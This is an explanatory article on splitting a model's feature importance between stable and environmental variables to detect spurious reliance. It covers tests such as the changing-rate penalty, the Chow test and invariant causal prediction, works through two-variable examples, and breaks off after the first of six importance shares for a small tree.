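# Splitting feature importance between stable and environmental variables to detect spurious reliance

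## What the split measures and how it is computed

A predictive model estimates a target, such as whether a patient has a disease, from input variables such as the patient's age, blood results and the ward that ordered the tests. Feature importance measures how much the model's estimates, or their accuracy, depend on one input. To split it, the analyst sorts the inputs into stable variables, whose relation to the target holds everywhere, and environmental variables, whose relation to the target changes with the place, time or source of the data, and then adds up the importance in each group. A large total in the environmental group is a warning that the model may fail on data from somewhere new.

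Spurious reliance means that a model's predictions depend on a relation that holds in the training data but fails where people use the model. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so a neural network can reach a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows. It then fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach. Measuring accuracy on more photographs from the same collection does not reveal the problem, because most cows in those photographs also stand on pasture.

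Tables of named variables have the same problem, but the stable and environmental groups are easier to list. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) trained a model to predict how often one optimisation algorithm beats another on a mathematical problem, using 59 numerical descriptors of that problem. Both algorithms use only the ranking of candidate solutions, so the researchers could stretch the scale of the solutions' values without changing how either algorithm behaves. The stretch altered 23 descriptors and left the other 36 unchanged. The model's R², the share of variation in the target that it explains, fell from 0.85 to 0.23, while a model restricted to the 36 unaltered descriptors had an R² of 0.45 both before and after the stretch. Since only the 23 descriptors changed, the fall must come from the first model's reliance on them.

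Few people who deploy a model can change its environment on demand like this. The split is attractive because, once the variables are sorted into stable and environmental, it needs no data from the new environment.

### Environments and the two kinds of variable

*Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments* (Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) defines an environment as a source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs and target. In practice it is a hospital, a year or a region. The record of which sample came from which source is easy to lose. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose makers shuffled together samples produced by different writers under different conditions. Shuffling makes the training and test data more alike, but it destroys the information about which relations vary between writers.

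A stable variable is an input whose statistical relation to the target is the same in every environment considered. An environmental variable is an input whose relation to the target changes between environments. "Environmental" refers to this change, not to nature or climate, so a billing code can be environmental and an outdoor temperature stable. Both names come from *Invariant Random Forest* (Liao, Wu and Yan, 2023). Other authors use "noisy", "unstable" or "spurious" to mean roughly the same thing as "environmental".

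This description is rough because "statistical relation" could refer to either of two distributions. Liao and colleagues call a variable stable if its distribution given the target, $P(X \mid Y)$, is the same in every environment. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) instead requires the distribution of the target given the selected variables, $P(Y \mid X)$, to be the same. The two definitions can disagree when the target is more common in one environment than in another. Suppose a test comes out positive in 70% of sick people and 30% of healthy people in every hospital. A positive result means a 70% chance of disease where half the patients are sick, but only about 21% where one in ten is sick. The test is therefore stable under Liao and colleagues' definition but not under the other.

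Kuang and colleagues add the stronger condition that, once the values of the stable variables are fixed, the remaining variables carry no further information about the target in any environment. If this holds, a correctly specified model with enough data does not need the remaining variables, and any importance they receive indicates a poor fit. If it does not hold, an environmental variable can carry real but unreliable information, and the most accurate model for the training data will use it. Tanaka and colleagues have this second case in mind when they define a spurious feature as one that adds information about the target during training but not during deployment. The example that gave the split its terms is also a case of this kind.

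### The two-variable example

Liao and colleagues set up a classification problem with a label $Y$ that is 0 or 1 with equal probability and two binary inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each input equals the label except when it is randomly flipped. The chance of a flip is 0.3 for $X_1$ in every environment. For $X_2$ it is 0.1 in the first training environment, 0.4 in the second, and 0.7 in the test environment. The table shows how often each input agrees with the label.

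| Input | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Both pooled | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ (stable) | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| $X_2$ (environmental) | 90% | 60% | 75% | 30% |

A decision tree predicts by passing each sample through a series of yes-or-no splits on single variables. At each node, the training algorithm picks the split that leaves the labels on each side least mixed. A common measure of mixing is Gini impurity, which for two classes equals $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the fraction of samples with label 1. The pooled training data have an impurity of 0.5. Splitting on $X_1$ reduces it to $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$, and splitting on $X_2$ reduces it to $2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.375$, so the algorithm picks $X_2$. Predicting the value of $X_2$ scores 30% in the test environment, which is well below chance, while predicting the value of $X_1$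 would have scored 70%.

If a tree splits only on the spurious variable $X_2$, adding a second level that splits both branches on $X_1$ does not change its predictions. Among pooled samples with $X_2 = 1$, the label is 1 in 87.5% of cases if $X_1$ is also 1, and still in 56% if $X_1$ is 0. The other branch is symmetric, so all four leaves predict the value of $X_2$.

The gap between 90% and 60% in the training data is a warning sign, but pooling the data hides it. The same thing happens in regression. In a linear example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the target equals $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $X_2$ equals the target plus noise of variance 1. Least squares on both inputs gives $X_1$ a weight of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. The weight on $X_2$ is 0.91 when $\sigma^2 = 10$ and 0.95 when $\sigma^2 = 20$. Only the regression on $X_1$ alone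 has the same coefficient in every environment.

### Four measures of importance

Of the several definitions of importance, four recur in work on the split. The two-level tree above, grown on the pooled data, is small enough for all four to be calculated by hand.

**Split-frequency importance** is the measure that Liao and colleagues used. Every time a tree splits on variable $j$, the importance of $j$ goes up by the fraction of training samples that reach that node:

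$$I_j = \sum_{m \,:\, \text{node } m \text{ splits on } j} \frac{n_m}{n},$$

where $n_m$ is the number of samples at node $m$ and $n$ the size of the training set. For a forest, which is a collection of trees that vote, one averages over the trees. Added over all variables, these numbers give the average count of splits that a training sample passes on its way down. In the example all samples pass one split on $X_2$ and one on $X_1$, so each variable gets 1. The measure registers use and ignores whether the use does any good. Google's *Variable importances*, a guide for users of decision trees, makes this point about simple node counts: a feature may turn up in many conditions because the model keeps trying and failing to generalise from it, as can happen with a column of record identifiers.

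**Impurity importance** credits a variable with the reduction in label mixing that its splits achieve. Writing $H(m)$ for the impurity of the samples at node $m$, $L$ and $R$ for the two nodes directly below it, and $w_L$ and $w_R$ for the fractions of its samples that go to each,

$$I_j = \sum_{m \,:\, \text{node } m \text{ splits on } j} \frac{n_m}{n}\big[H(m) - w_L H(L) - w_R H(R)\big].$$

The tree-growing algorithm maximises the bracketed quantity at each node, so the measure is a by-product of training. For numerical targets, mean squared error can replace Gini impurity. In the example, $X_2$ has an importance of 0.125 and $X_1$ about 0.047. Many software packages call this measure Gini importance or mean decrease in impurity.

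**Permutation importance** treats the model as a black box. The analyst shuffles the values of variable $j$ between samples, which breaks the variable's link to everything else, and records the loss of accuracy:

$$I_j = A(f, D) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A\big(f, D^{(j,k)}\big).$$

Here $A(f, D)$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on data $D$, and $D^{(j,k)}$ is the same data after the $k$-th shuffle of variable $j$. On the pooled training data, shuffling $X_2$ lowers accuracy by 25 points, from 75% to 50%. Shuffling $X_1$ changes no prediction, so its importance is zero even though half the tree's levels use it. A variable with low importance may still be informative because, as Google notes, a robust model may still perform well after losing any one feature.

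**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when the variables in a set $S$ keep their actual values and random draws from the data replace the others. The Shapley value of variable $j$ for one prediction is its average contribution over all orders in which variables can be revealed:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,p\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big], \qquad I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\phi_j^{(i)}\big|,$$

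with $p$ the number of variables. The second formula turns values for single predictions into one importance for the whole model. If the tree returns probabilities, every sample in the example gets a contribution of 0.219 from $X_2$ and 0.156 from $X_1$, up or down depending on the input. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) also describes a version that divides up the model's performance instead of its output.

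### From importances to a share

With a measure in hand, the procedure has six steps.

1. Sort every input into the stable or the environmental group, before looking at any importances. Analysts do this with statistical tests across environments or with expert knowledge.
2. Choose an importance measure and report which one it is.
3. Compute it on stated data. Split-frequency and impurity importance normally come from the samples that grew the tree, whereas permutation importance and Shapley values can use any dataset.
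4. Sum the importances within each group.
5. Divide the environmental sum by the total. The result is the environmental share.
6. Compare the share with the value it would have if importance were spread evenly over the variables.

In symbols, with $E$ for the set of environmental variables,

$$\text{environmental share} = \frac{\sum_{j \in E} I_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{p} I_j}, \qquad \text{even-spread baseline} = \frac{|E|}{p}.$$

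The baseline for the two-level tree is 50%. The share is 50% by split frequency, 58% by Shapley values, 73% by impurity and 100% by permutation, so a share is hard to interpret without knowing which importance measure was used.

The choice of data in step 3 can matter as much. In the test environment, $X_2$ agrees with the label only 30% of the time, so shuffling it raises accuracy from 30% to 50%, and its permutation importance is $-20$ points. The importance of $X_1$ is still zero, so the environmental share is $-20/-20$, or 100%. The share is also 100% on the training data, where $X_2$ has an importance of $+25$ points. A share can therefore hide a change of sign, and it can fall outside the range from 0 to 100% when some importances are positive and others are negative. Reporting the two sums next to the share is safer.

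When several variables are nearly identical, the tree-growing algorithm chooses among them more or less at random, and Porvatov, Dukhovny and Lange (2026) point out in *How Many Trees in a Random Forest?* that this choice decides which variable gets the credit. Summing importance within groups helps when the near-copies all belong to one group, because the group's sum should hardly change, but if one copy is stable and another environmental, the random choice directly affects each group's share.

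*From Counting Stations to City-Wide Estimates* (2024), which estimates bicycle traffic across a city, also argues against summing the importances of individual variables at all. With tree-based measures, variables that contribute little still receive some importance, so the sum inflates groups with many members. The paper also rejects summing permutation importances, because the model still has the rest of the group when one variable is shuffled, so individual shuffles understate the group's combined effect. It shuffles the whole group at once instead.

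The sum can also overstate a group's importance. For models that predict by adding one curve per variable, *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) computes group importance by adding the group's contributions for each sample, taking the absolute value, and averaging across samples. Suppose two environmental variables contribute +2 and −1.5 to a prediction. Their absolute contributions sum to 3.5, but together they move the prediction by only 0.5. Group importance can never exceed the sum of single importances, and it may be far smaller. An assessment of how much a model's output depends on the environmental variables as a block should probably include group importance as well as the plain sum.

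Step 6 deals with the most obvious distortion, which is that a bigger group tends to have a bigger sum. Two simulated tasks from Liao and colleagues show how much the baseline can vary. Their classification task has $d$ stable and $d$ environmental variables, so the baseline is 50% whatever $d$ is. Their regression task, according to their equations, has $d$ stable variables and one environmental variable, so the baseline is $1/(d+1)$. An environmental share of 20% in that task would be below the 33% baseline when $d$ is 2, but more than four times the 4.8% baseline when $d$ is 20. For the 59 descriptors in Tanaka and colleagues' study, the baseline would be 23/59, or 39%.

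The baseline is still crude because it depends on how the analyst lays out the table. Recording a patient's ward as twelve yes-or-no columns instead of one raises the environmental count by eleven without adding information. The baseline also should not be treated as a target. A model that ignored the groups could be far from it simply because the stable variables predict better, and a model exactly at the baseline may still rely on one environmental variable heavily enough to fail.

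### Where the practice comes from

Liao and colleagues built a forest whose growing rule penalizes splits that behave differently across training environments. They wanted to check that it worked for the intended reason, which accuracy in the test environment could not show alone. Because they had generated the data themselves, they knew which variables were stable. They summed split-frequency importance separately over the stable and environmental variables and found that the environmental sum fell as the penalty grew. They reported the two sums without converting them to a share or comparing them with a baseline. Using the same sums to judge a finished model on real data, where nobody is certain which variables belong in which group, goes considerably beyond what they did.

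Scoring the two groups separately is an older practice that began with linear models, where a coefficient is already a sort of importance. Arjovsky and colleagues simulated data with ten causal and ten non-causal inputs in three training environments. For each method, they reported the error on the causal weights and, separately, the size of the non-causal weights, which should be zero. Their results show that a low environmental share does not necessarily mean a model uses the stable variables well. Invariant causal prediction, an earlier method that keeps only variables that pass a test for invariance, put little weight on the non-causal inputs but had large errors on the causal ones, because it tended to reject most variables of either kind.

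Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, put such figures next to a measure of failure. In their simulations the true coefficients of the unstable variables are zero, so the reported error on those coefficients is just the sum of their absolute estimates, a close relative of summed environmental importance. They also reported how much prediction error varied across many test environments. With ordinary least squares on ten variables, the two quantities rose together as the researchers strengthened the misleading correlation in the training data:

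| Strength of the training bias | Summed weight on unstable variables | Spread of error across test environments |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.243 | 0.058 |
| 1.7 | 0.332 | 0.090 |
| 2.0 | 0.441 | 0.144 |

That is encouraging for the split, though it is one method on one family of simulated data. Another row of results from Kuang and colleagues fits less well. With forty variables, least squares put a summed weight of 0.661 on the unstable group, and their own reweighting method put 0.606 there. Yet the spread of error was 0.138 for least squares and only 0.073 for reweighting. A plausible reason is that only four of the twenty unstable variables changed their relation to the target between environments in that simulation. Weight on the other sixteen adds to the sum but does no comparable harm when the environment changes.

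The first question is whether models with a larger environmental share lose more accuracy in new environments, and by enough to make the share useful. Research on attribution methods, which assign parts of a prediction to parts of the input, offers mixed evidence. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), the fraction of attribution falling on a planted image patch rose as the patch became more common in the training pictures. But *Hide and Seek* (2026) found that all three variants of one established method failed to follow a model's real reliance consistently across datasets.

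Whether the share is causal evidence depends on whether the stable features are causes of the target, and the founding examples differ on this. In the linear example of Arjovsky and colleagues, the stable input is a cause of the target and the unstable one is an effect. Kuang and colleagues define stable features as those with a causal effect on the outcome. But in the two-variable example of Liao and colleagues, the label generates both $X_1$ and $X_2$, so both are effects of the target. A tree that used only $X_1$ would have an environmental share of zero and keep its 70% accuracy in all three environments, even though $X_1$ is not a cause of the label.

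## How variables are sorted into stable and environmental

The environmental share of importance depends on how the variables are labeled as much as on the model, since relabeling one important variable moves all of its importance to the other group. In a simulation, researchers write the equations that generate the data, so they know which relations change. To label variables in real data, they can ask experts who know how the data came about or test which relations differ between environments.

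Labels known by construction are certain, but they exist only for artificial data and for unusual cases like that of Tanaka and colleagues, where mathematics alone determines which descriptors a change of scale can affect. Expert labels, such as those for 16 real tabular datasets, rest on judgement. An analyst can make that judgement explicit by drawing a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. *Beyond Discriminant Patterns* (Du, Ramamoorthy and colleagues, 2021) gives a rule for reading the labels off such a graph. The analyst marks where a change of environment might intervene. Direct causes of the target are stable as long as nothing intervenes on the target itself. An effect of the target is environmental if an intervention falls on the path from the target to that effect.

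In their example, the target affects $X_1$ directly but affects $X_2$ only through an unrecorded variable. If the environment changes how that variable responds to the target, $X_2$ becomes unstable while $X_1$ stays stable. The rule depends on an accurate causal graph, which Du and colleagues concede is usually hard to obtain. That is the main reason to look for a test that needs only data with environment labels.

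### The changing-rate theorem

Liao and colleagues derived a test for decision trees that sorts variables into stable and environmental. They assume that in environment $e$ the label $Y$ is 1 with probability $\eta^e$, and that the inputs are then drawn conditional on the label. They call a variable $X$ stable if $P(X \mid Y)$ is the same in every environment.

Take one node of a tree and one environment, and let $A$ be the event that a sample goes to the left in a candidate split, for instance $X_j \le c$. The two changing rates measure how much more common each label is after the split than before it:

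$$\mathrm{CR}^1 = \frac{P(Y=1 \mid A)}{P(Y=1)}, \qquad \mathrm{CR}^0 = \frac{P(Y=0 \mid A)}{P(Y=0)}.$$

By Bayes' rule, $P(Y=1 \mid A) = P(Y=1)\,P(A \mid Y=1)/P(A)$. Dividing both sides by $P(Y=1)$ gives $\mathrm{CR}^1 = P(A \mid Y=1)/P(A)$, and the same step for the other label gives $\mathrm{CR}^0 = P(A \mid Y=0)/P(A)$. When one rate is divided by the other, $P(A)$ cancels:

$$\frac{\mathrm{CR}^1}{\mathrm{CR}^0} = \frac{P(A \mid Y=1)}{P(A \mid Y=0)}.$$

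The right-hand side contains only the distribution of the splitting variable given the label. For a stable variable this distribution is the same everywhere, so the ratio is too. The base rate $\eta^e$ no longer appears, so the ratio stays constant even if the disease is much more common in one hospital than in another.

In the two-variable example, let $A$ be the event that the variable equals 1. $X_1$ equals 1 in 70% of samples with $Y=1$ and in 30% of samples with $Y=0$, so its ratio is 7/3 in both training environments. For $X_2$ the ratio is 0.9/0.1 in the first environment and 0.6/0.4 in the second. Liao and colleagues turn the disagreement between environments into a penalty $L$, the largest ratio divided by the smallest, minus 1:

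| Input | Ratio in environment 1 | Ratio in environment 2 | Penalty $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 7/3 | 7/3 | 0 |
| $X_2$ | 9 | 1.5 | 5 |

The tree-growing algorithm then picks the split that minimises $G + \lambda L$, where $G$ is the average impurity after the split and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty $L$. At the root of the example tree, splitting on $X_2$ now scores $0.375 + 5\lambda$ and splitting on $X_1$ scores 0.42, so the algorithm picks $X_1$ when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.009. Liao and colleagues used weights of 1, 5 and 10, and at these weights the penalised forest outperformed an ordinary one on their simulated classification task.

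Liao and colleagues never needed to label a variable, because their penalty acts on one split at a time. Labeling variables requires choosing a cut-off for $L$, which is harder than the example suggests because sampling error makes $L$ positive even for a stable variable. With 100 samples per environment, $X_1$ would typically get a penalty of about 0.25 instead of 0. The error grows as environments are added, since $L$ compares the two most extreme ones. Liao and colleagues add a dummy sample to the counts, but only to avoid dividing by zero.

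The theorem also holds in only one direction, so an environmental variable can still have $L = 0$. Suppose a binary variable equals 1 in 60% of positive and 20% of negative cases in one environment, and in 90% and 30% in another. The variable is clearly environmental, but the ratio for the event "equals 1" is 3 in both environments, so $L$ is 0. For the event "equals 0", the ratios are 0.5 and 0.14, and $L$ is 2.5. Swapping the codes 0 and 1 would therefore change the variable's classification, so it seems sensible to compute the penalty for both sides of a split.

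Nodes below the root add a complication because they contain only the samples that passed earlier splits, and some of those splits may use environmental variables. This selection causes no problem if stable and environmental variables are independent given the label. But if they are still correlated, selecting on an environmental variable can change the distribution of a stable one by different amounts in different environments, so the ratio may not stay constant.

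### The Chow test and groups proposed by a language model

For numerical targets, Liao and colleagues replace the ratio with the change in the target's average after a split, and penalise variance in that change across environments. A more established option is the Chow test, which checks whether one regression line fits several groups of data. *MOTIF* (Jang, Yun and colleagues, 2026) used this test in predicting the bandgap, an electronic property, of 753 layered crystals called halide perovskites. The crystals contain organic molecules, and the model had to work on families of molecules missing from its training data.

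Nobody had divided these crystals into environments, so Jang and colleagues had a large language model classify the 313 distinct molecules along nine chemical axes, such as size, polarity and flexibility. Each axis has two to four groups and is a candidate way to define environments. They discarded an axis if one group held more than 85% of the training samples, since the remaining groups would be too small for a reliable test.

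For each feature and each axis, they compared one regression on all samples with separate regressions in the $G$ groups:

$$F = \frac{(\mathrm{SSE}_{\text{pooled}} - \mathrm{SSE}_{\text{sep}})/((G-1)p)}{\mathrm{SSE}_{\text{sep}}/(N-Gp)}.$$

SSE is the sum of squared errors of the pooled or the separate fits, $p$ is the number of parameters in each regression, and $N$ is the number of samples. A large $F$ means that the separate lines fit much better than the common one. The p-value is the probability of an $F$ at least this large if one line holds for all groups. Jang and colleagues treated a feature as stable if its p-value was above 0.01.

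Features are therefore labeled stable by default and lose that label only on strong evidence of change. Jang and colleagues call the 0.01 threshold intentionally strict, but it leaves more features labeled stable than the usual 0.05 would. The test also covers only linear relationships. If the regressions include an intercept, as they normally do, a feature can fail the test because the groups differ in average bandgap, even when its slope is the same in every group.

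The labels also depend on the axis, so a feature may be stable across molecule sizes and environmental across polarities. Jang and colleagues checked the language model's choice of axes, keeping an axis only if the model built on its stable features had a lower error on held-out training groups than a baseline without that selection. The average error over six unseen families fell from 0.122 to 0.111 electronvolts, improving in four families and worsening in two. Choosing the best axis for each family with hindsight would have reduced it to 0.100. This is decent evidence that the labels help prediction, but it doesn't show whether any particular label is right.

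### Variables that are stable only in combination

MOTIF's screening step tests one feature at a time, and so does the changing-rate penalty at the root of a tree. Both can go wrong when the inputs are correlated. Suppose the target is $Y = aA + bB + \text{noise}$ in every environment. A regression on $A$ alone has the slope $a + bs$, where $s$ is the slope of $B$ on $A$. If $s$ differs between two hospitals, the slope on $A$ differs too, even though the effect $a$ is the same in both.

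An example from Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, shows how completely single-variable tests can fail. The target is always $A + B$ plus noise. In the first environment $B$ equals $-A$ plus noise, in the second an experimenter sets $A$ to zero, and in the third the experimenter sets $B$ to zero. With noise of variance 1 throughout, the regression slopes are:

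| Environment | $A$ alone | $B$ alone | $A$ and $B$ together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 0 | 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| $A$ set to zero | no variation in $A$ | 1 | 1 for $B$ |
| $B$ set to zero | 1 | no variation in $B$ | 1 for $A$ |

Tested separately, both variables look environmental. Together they predict the target by the same formula everywhere.

Invariant causal prediction, the method that Peters and colleagues proposed, deals with this by testing sets of variables. It has three steps.

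1. For every subset of the inputs, including the empty one, test whether the distribution of the target given that subset is the same in all environments. In the linear version this is a Chow test of each environment against the rest.
2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Report only the variables that belong to every subset that passed.

If the environments do not intervene on the target, and no unrecorded variable influences both the target and its causes, the full set of direct causes is one of the invariant subsets. The reported set can contain a non-cause only if the test wrongly rejects the full set of direct causes. A valid test at the 5% level makes this error at most 5% of the time.

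Because of this guarantee, the method may report very little. In the example above, the target happens to have the same distribution in all three environments, so the empty subset passes and the method reports nothing. Such exact cancellation is rare, but low statistical power is a more ordinary cause of empty or incomplete results. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) notes that the method can have little power to identify causes at moderate sample sizes, and that searching all subsets becomes prohibitively slow as variables are added.

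Low statistical power can make the environmental share too small or too large, depending on the test. When a test on single features has weak evidence, it leaves variables in the stable group, which makes the share too small. When invariant causal prediction has weak evidence, more subsets pass and fewer variables appear in all of them, so treating every unreported variable as environmental makes the share too large. Variables that neither test settles are probably better kept in a separate group, with the share computed once counting them as stable and once counting them as environmental.

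Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, worked out that with unlimited data, the subsets that should pass are exactly those that contain every direct cause of the target and none of its direct or indirect effects. This requires that the target be undisturbed, that the environments reveal every effect of the target as unstable, and that they reveal when a direct cause is missing. Either of the last two conditions can fail while the other holds. Even when both hold, a variable that is neither a cause nor an effect can be added to the set of causes without making it unstable, so the set of causes is only the smallest of many that pass. Patel therefore treats invariance as a property of sets, and on this view a label for a single variable is always something of a simplification.

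The tests themselves can also be unreliable. In Patel's experiments, two natural test designs rejected a truly invariant set 49.3% and 100% of the time, when they should have rejected it 5% of the time. Tests with error rates this high would put many stable variables in the environmental group.

*Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams and colleagues, 2019) provides a graded score for cases where a yes-or-no label seems too crude. The method fits a regression on each of many subsets of the variables and averages the regressions that both predict well and pass a stability test. It then repeats the averaging without the stability test. A variable's score is the difference between its importance in the two averages, and a variable that is important only in the second is probably an unstable predictor. In simulations with eleven variables and five training environments,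 this score identified the unstable predictors better than the importances from ordinary regression, which could not separate them from the stable ones.

Pfister and colleagues also applied the method to liver samples from 57 strains of mice on low-fat or high-fat diets, with diet as the environment. They measured 3,939 proteins and asked which were related to one protein involved in making cholesterol, and whether each relation was the same on both diets. Many of the proteins they selected belong to the known cholesterol pathway or a neighbouring one. This supports their choice of proteins more than their labels of stable or environmental, because being in a pathway does not show whether a protein's relation depends on diet. Trying every subset is infeasible beyond about 15 variables, so for larger problems they first screen for predictive variables and then sample subsets at random.

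### Stable, causal and anti-causal variables

Some of these tests look for causes, but a stable variable need not be a cause of the target. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with lung cancer diagnosis. Smoking is a cause of the disease. Signs of illness on a chest X-ray are anti-causal, meaning they are effects of the target, but they look the same in every hospital, so a model can rely on them in a new one. The paper also classes the marks that technicians put on X-rays as anti-causal, but these vary between hospitals.

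The $P(X \mid Y)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$ definitions of stability classify smoking and the X-ray signs in opposite ways. Suppose that, among patients sent for a scan, 70% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers have cancer in every hospital. The changing-rate ratio for smoking is 2.33 in a hospital where half the patients smoke and 3.81 in one where one in five does. The penalty is 0.63, so smoking looks environmental even though its effect on cancer has not changed. The theorem is still correct, but it does not apply here because it assumes that the label generates the inputs, and smoking comes before the cancer. The $P(Y \mid X)$ definition has the reverse problem with X-ray signs, because the probability of cancer given a sign shifts with the base rate, as with any test result.

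| Variable | What differs between hospitals | Test of $P(X \mid Y)$ | Test of $P(Y \mid X)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | share of smokers | environmental | stable |
| X-ray signs | how common cancer is | stable | environmental |
| Technicians' marks | marking habits | environmental | environmental |

A hospital with more smokers will also have more cancer, so both errors can occur in the same data. If hospitals differ only in their share of smokers, testing smoking and X-ray signs together, as in invariant causal prediction, would show that $P(Y \mid X)$ is stable.

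Pfister and colleagues describe the variables that such a set can safely include. Their "stable blanket" consists of the target's direct causes, the direct effects that changes between environments do not reach, and the other causes of those effects. If nothing changes between environments, the stable blanket is the smallest set that makes all other variables redundant for prediction. If the changes reach every variable except the target, only the direct causes remain. An effect of the target may therefore be stable across three hospitals but become environmental when a fourth joins the study.

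A variable can also be stable without being a cause or an effect of the target. *Feature salience* (2026) describes a common cause of an input and the target that acts through biological mechanisms that are the same everywhere. The input and the target are then correlated in every population, so a model that uses the correlation might transfer well.

Conversely, a real cause can look unstable because of a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that influences both the cause and the target. *When Shift Happens* (2025) treats shifts in such confounders as a defining difference between environments. Let $X = H + \text{noise}$ and $Y = X + H + \text{noise}$, with $H$ unrecorded and both noises of variance 1. The effect of $X$ on $Y$ is always 1, but regressing $Y$ on $X$ gives a slope of 1.5 in an environment where $H$ has variance 1 and 1.8 where it has variance 4. With enough data, a Chow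 test would therefore label $X$ environmental. This label is right if the aim is to predict failure in new places, because predictions from $X$ alone go wrong when $H$ shifts. It would be wrong only as a statement about causes. *When Shift Happens* also argues that adding informative non-causal variables can improve predictions under such shifts, so removing all non-causal variables may make a model worse.

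### Environments that are too few, too alike or guessed

All of the statistical tests compare environments, so they need at least two. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the cows and camels example. If 90% of the animals in a single collection of 1,000 labelled pictures stand on the expected background, the tests can't detect that the background is a spurious cue. They can once there is a second collection in which only 70% do, because the association between animal and background differs between the two.

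Two environments may not be enough to identify which variables are stable. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* constructs cases with two inputs in which two different sets of inputs both appear invariant in the first two environments, and only a third environment rules one of them out. In one case, the first input alone passes in two environments, but only the pair is invariant in all three. For a linear classifier on normally distributed anti-causal features, Wald and colleagues prove that being calibrated in every training environment, so that predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, forces the weights on spurious features to zero. The proof requires more than twice as many environments as spurious features, so ten spurious features would require at least 21 environments, such as hospitals.

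Few real datasets have that many environments. But Peters and colleagues prove that a single well-placed intervention can identify all direct causes in some linear models, while an intervention on a variable unrelated to the rest does not help. What differs between the environments therefore matters at least as much as how many there are.

When the training environments are more alike, a fitted model can rely more heavily on an environmental variable, while a test is more likely to classify that variable as stable. In a small model from Pfister and colleagues, the target is $X_1$ plus noise, and $X_2$ is the target plus noise plus a shift that depends on the environment. If the shifts have variance $V$ across the training environments, least squares on the pooled data gives $X_2$ a weight of $1/(2+V)$. When $V$ is 8, the weight is 0.1. When $V$ is close to zero, the weight is nearly 0.5 and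 the difference between environments is almost too small to detect.

Methods that learn invariant features directly also have trouble with limited diversity. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *DivIL* that limited diversity can lead these methods to keep shortcuts or drop useful stable features. Very different environments can also be a problem. Patel points out that if one hospital treats only children and another only adults, their data cannot show whether age has the same relation to the target in both.

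Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that unrecorded environments cannot be inferred from the data without further assumptions. Their example has two binary inputs and two equally large environments. In one version, $X_1$ agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments, while $X_2$ agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In the other version, $X_2$ agrees 85% of the time in both, while $X_1$ agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. The two versions produce the same dataset when pooled, so no algorithm given only the pooled inputs and labels can tell which variable is stable.

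Lin and colleagues built both versions from handwritten digits, with shape as $X_1$ and colour as $X_2$, and measured accuracy in a test environment where the unstable feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time:

| Training method | Shape stable | Colour stable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization, true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Environments inferred from the data | 67.2% | 17.8% |

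The method in the last row comes from *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020). It searches for the grouping of samples that makes a reference model's predictions appear most unstable. According to the paper, this is guaranteed to give the starkest contrast only if the reference model relies entirely on the spurious feature. In the colour-stable version, colour is both the stable feature and the better predictor, so an ordinary reference model relies mostly on it. The grouping then makes colour look unstable, and the method learns shape instead. An analyst who used these groups to sort variables would wrongly label colour as environmental and shape as stable.

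Extra information about each sample, such as its date or location, can make up for missing environment labels, and Lin and colleagues give conditions under which it is sufficient. Peters and colleagues add that the variable used to split the samples must not be the target or anything the target affects. For example, patients can be grouped by year of admission but not by length of stay, because sicker patients stay longer. Grouping by length of stay could make a genuine cause of the disease appear to change its relation to the target from one group to the next.

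## Why importance measures give different splits for the same model

Two analysts who agree on which variables are environmental can still compute very different shares for the same model if they use different importance measures. Some of the gap is legitimate, because the measures quantify different things, and some comes from known biases. For the depth-two tree in the two-variable example, the share ranged from 50% to 100% even though the data had no sampling error.

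### One tree, six shares

Take 800 training samples, 400 from each environment, in exactly the expected proportions. The tree splits on $X_2$ at the root and on $X_1$ in both branches, which gives four leaves:

| $X_2$ | $X_1$ | Samples | Samples with label 1 | Predicted probability | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 240 | 210 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 160 | 90 | 0.5625 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 160 | 70 | 0.4375 | 0 |
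| 0 | 0 | 240 | 30 | 0.125 | 0 |

The predicted class always equals $X_2$, but the predicted probability depends on both inputs.

Split frequency gives each variable a score of 1, so the environmental share is 50%. Pruning the tree's second level would raise that share to 100% without changing any predicted class.

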